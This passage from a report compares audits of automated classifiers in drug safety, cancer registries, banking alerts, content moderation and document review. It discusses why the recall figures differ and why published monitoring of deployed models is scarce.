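| Swedish agency | Test before launch | Two assessors; earlier verdict hidden | 200, plus 3,443 later reports tested against agency labels | Model 66%; assessors 74% and 77% | No clear decline |
| Kentucky registry | Test of a replacement, with a one-off audit of labels | Two specialists and an adjudicator; reading blind | 600 re-read, from 418,166 tested | 99.7%, against labels with many errors | No, single audit |
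| British Columbia registry | Audit of a model in use | Experts; earlier classifications hidden | 1,506 planned, all flagged by eMaRC | 98% in a separate test | Discrepancies, but no documented decline |
| U.S. Bank | Repeated monitoring | Bank investigators; no blinding described | Samples just under the alert limits, 2007–2012 | Can't be calculated | Persistent under-reporting, but no documented decline |
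| Pinterest | Repeated monitoring | Mostly a language model | Weighted samples of content | Measures harmful views instead | No documented fall in recall |
| Redgrave | One-off audit | One expert; earlier decisions hidden | Random sample of a whole collection | 64% | No, single audit |

A higher figure in this table doesn't necessarily mean a better system. Kentucky's 99.7% and Redgrave's 64% come from different tasks and different ways of setting the correct answers. Kentucky used quick decisions by one person on reports, most of which had passed through a filter. Redgrave's expert read documents from the whole collection, including those the earlier review had discarded. A random sample that includes discarded records gives better evidence of recall, even if the figure is lower.

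The shortage of monitoring results may partly reflect what organisations choose to publish. CIOMS notes that much of the AI work in drug safety has been experimental. Its examples of systems in routine use include the Swedish triage, as well as literature screening for the European Medicines Agency's side-effect database and at Lareb, the Dutch drug-safety centre. It adds that drug companies may rely largely on software from suppliers, who haven't described their systems publicly. The European Medicines Agency holds companies responsible for monitoring and documenting how their models perform, so some probably have recall figures they haven't released.

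Without those figures, the lack of a documented decline is weak evidence that recall stays stable. Most published tests ended before the classifier went into use, so they would not have detected a later fall.
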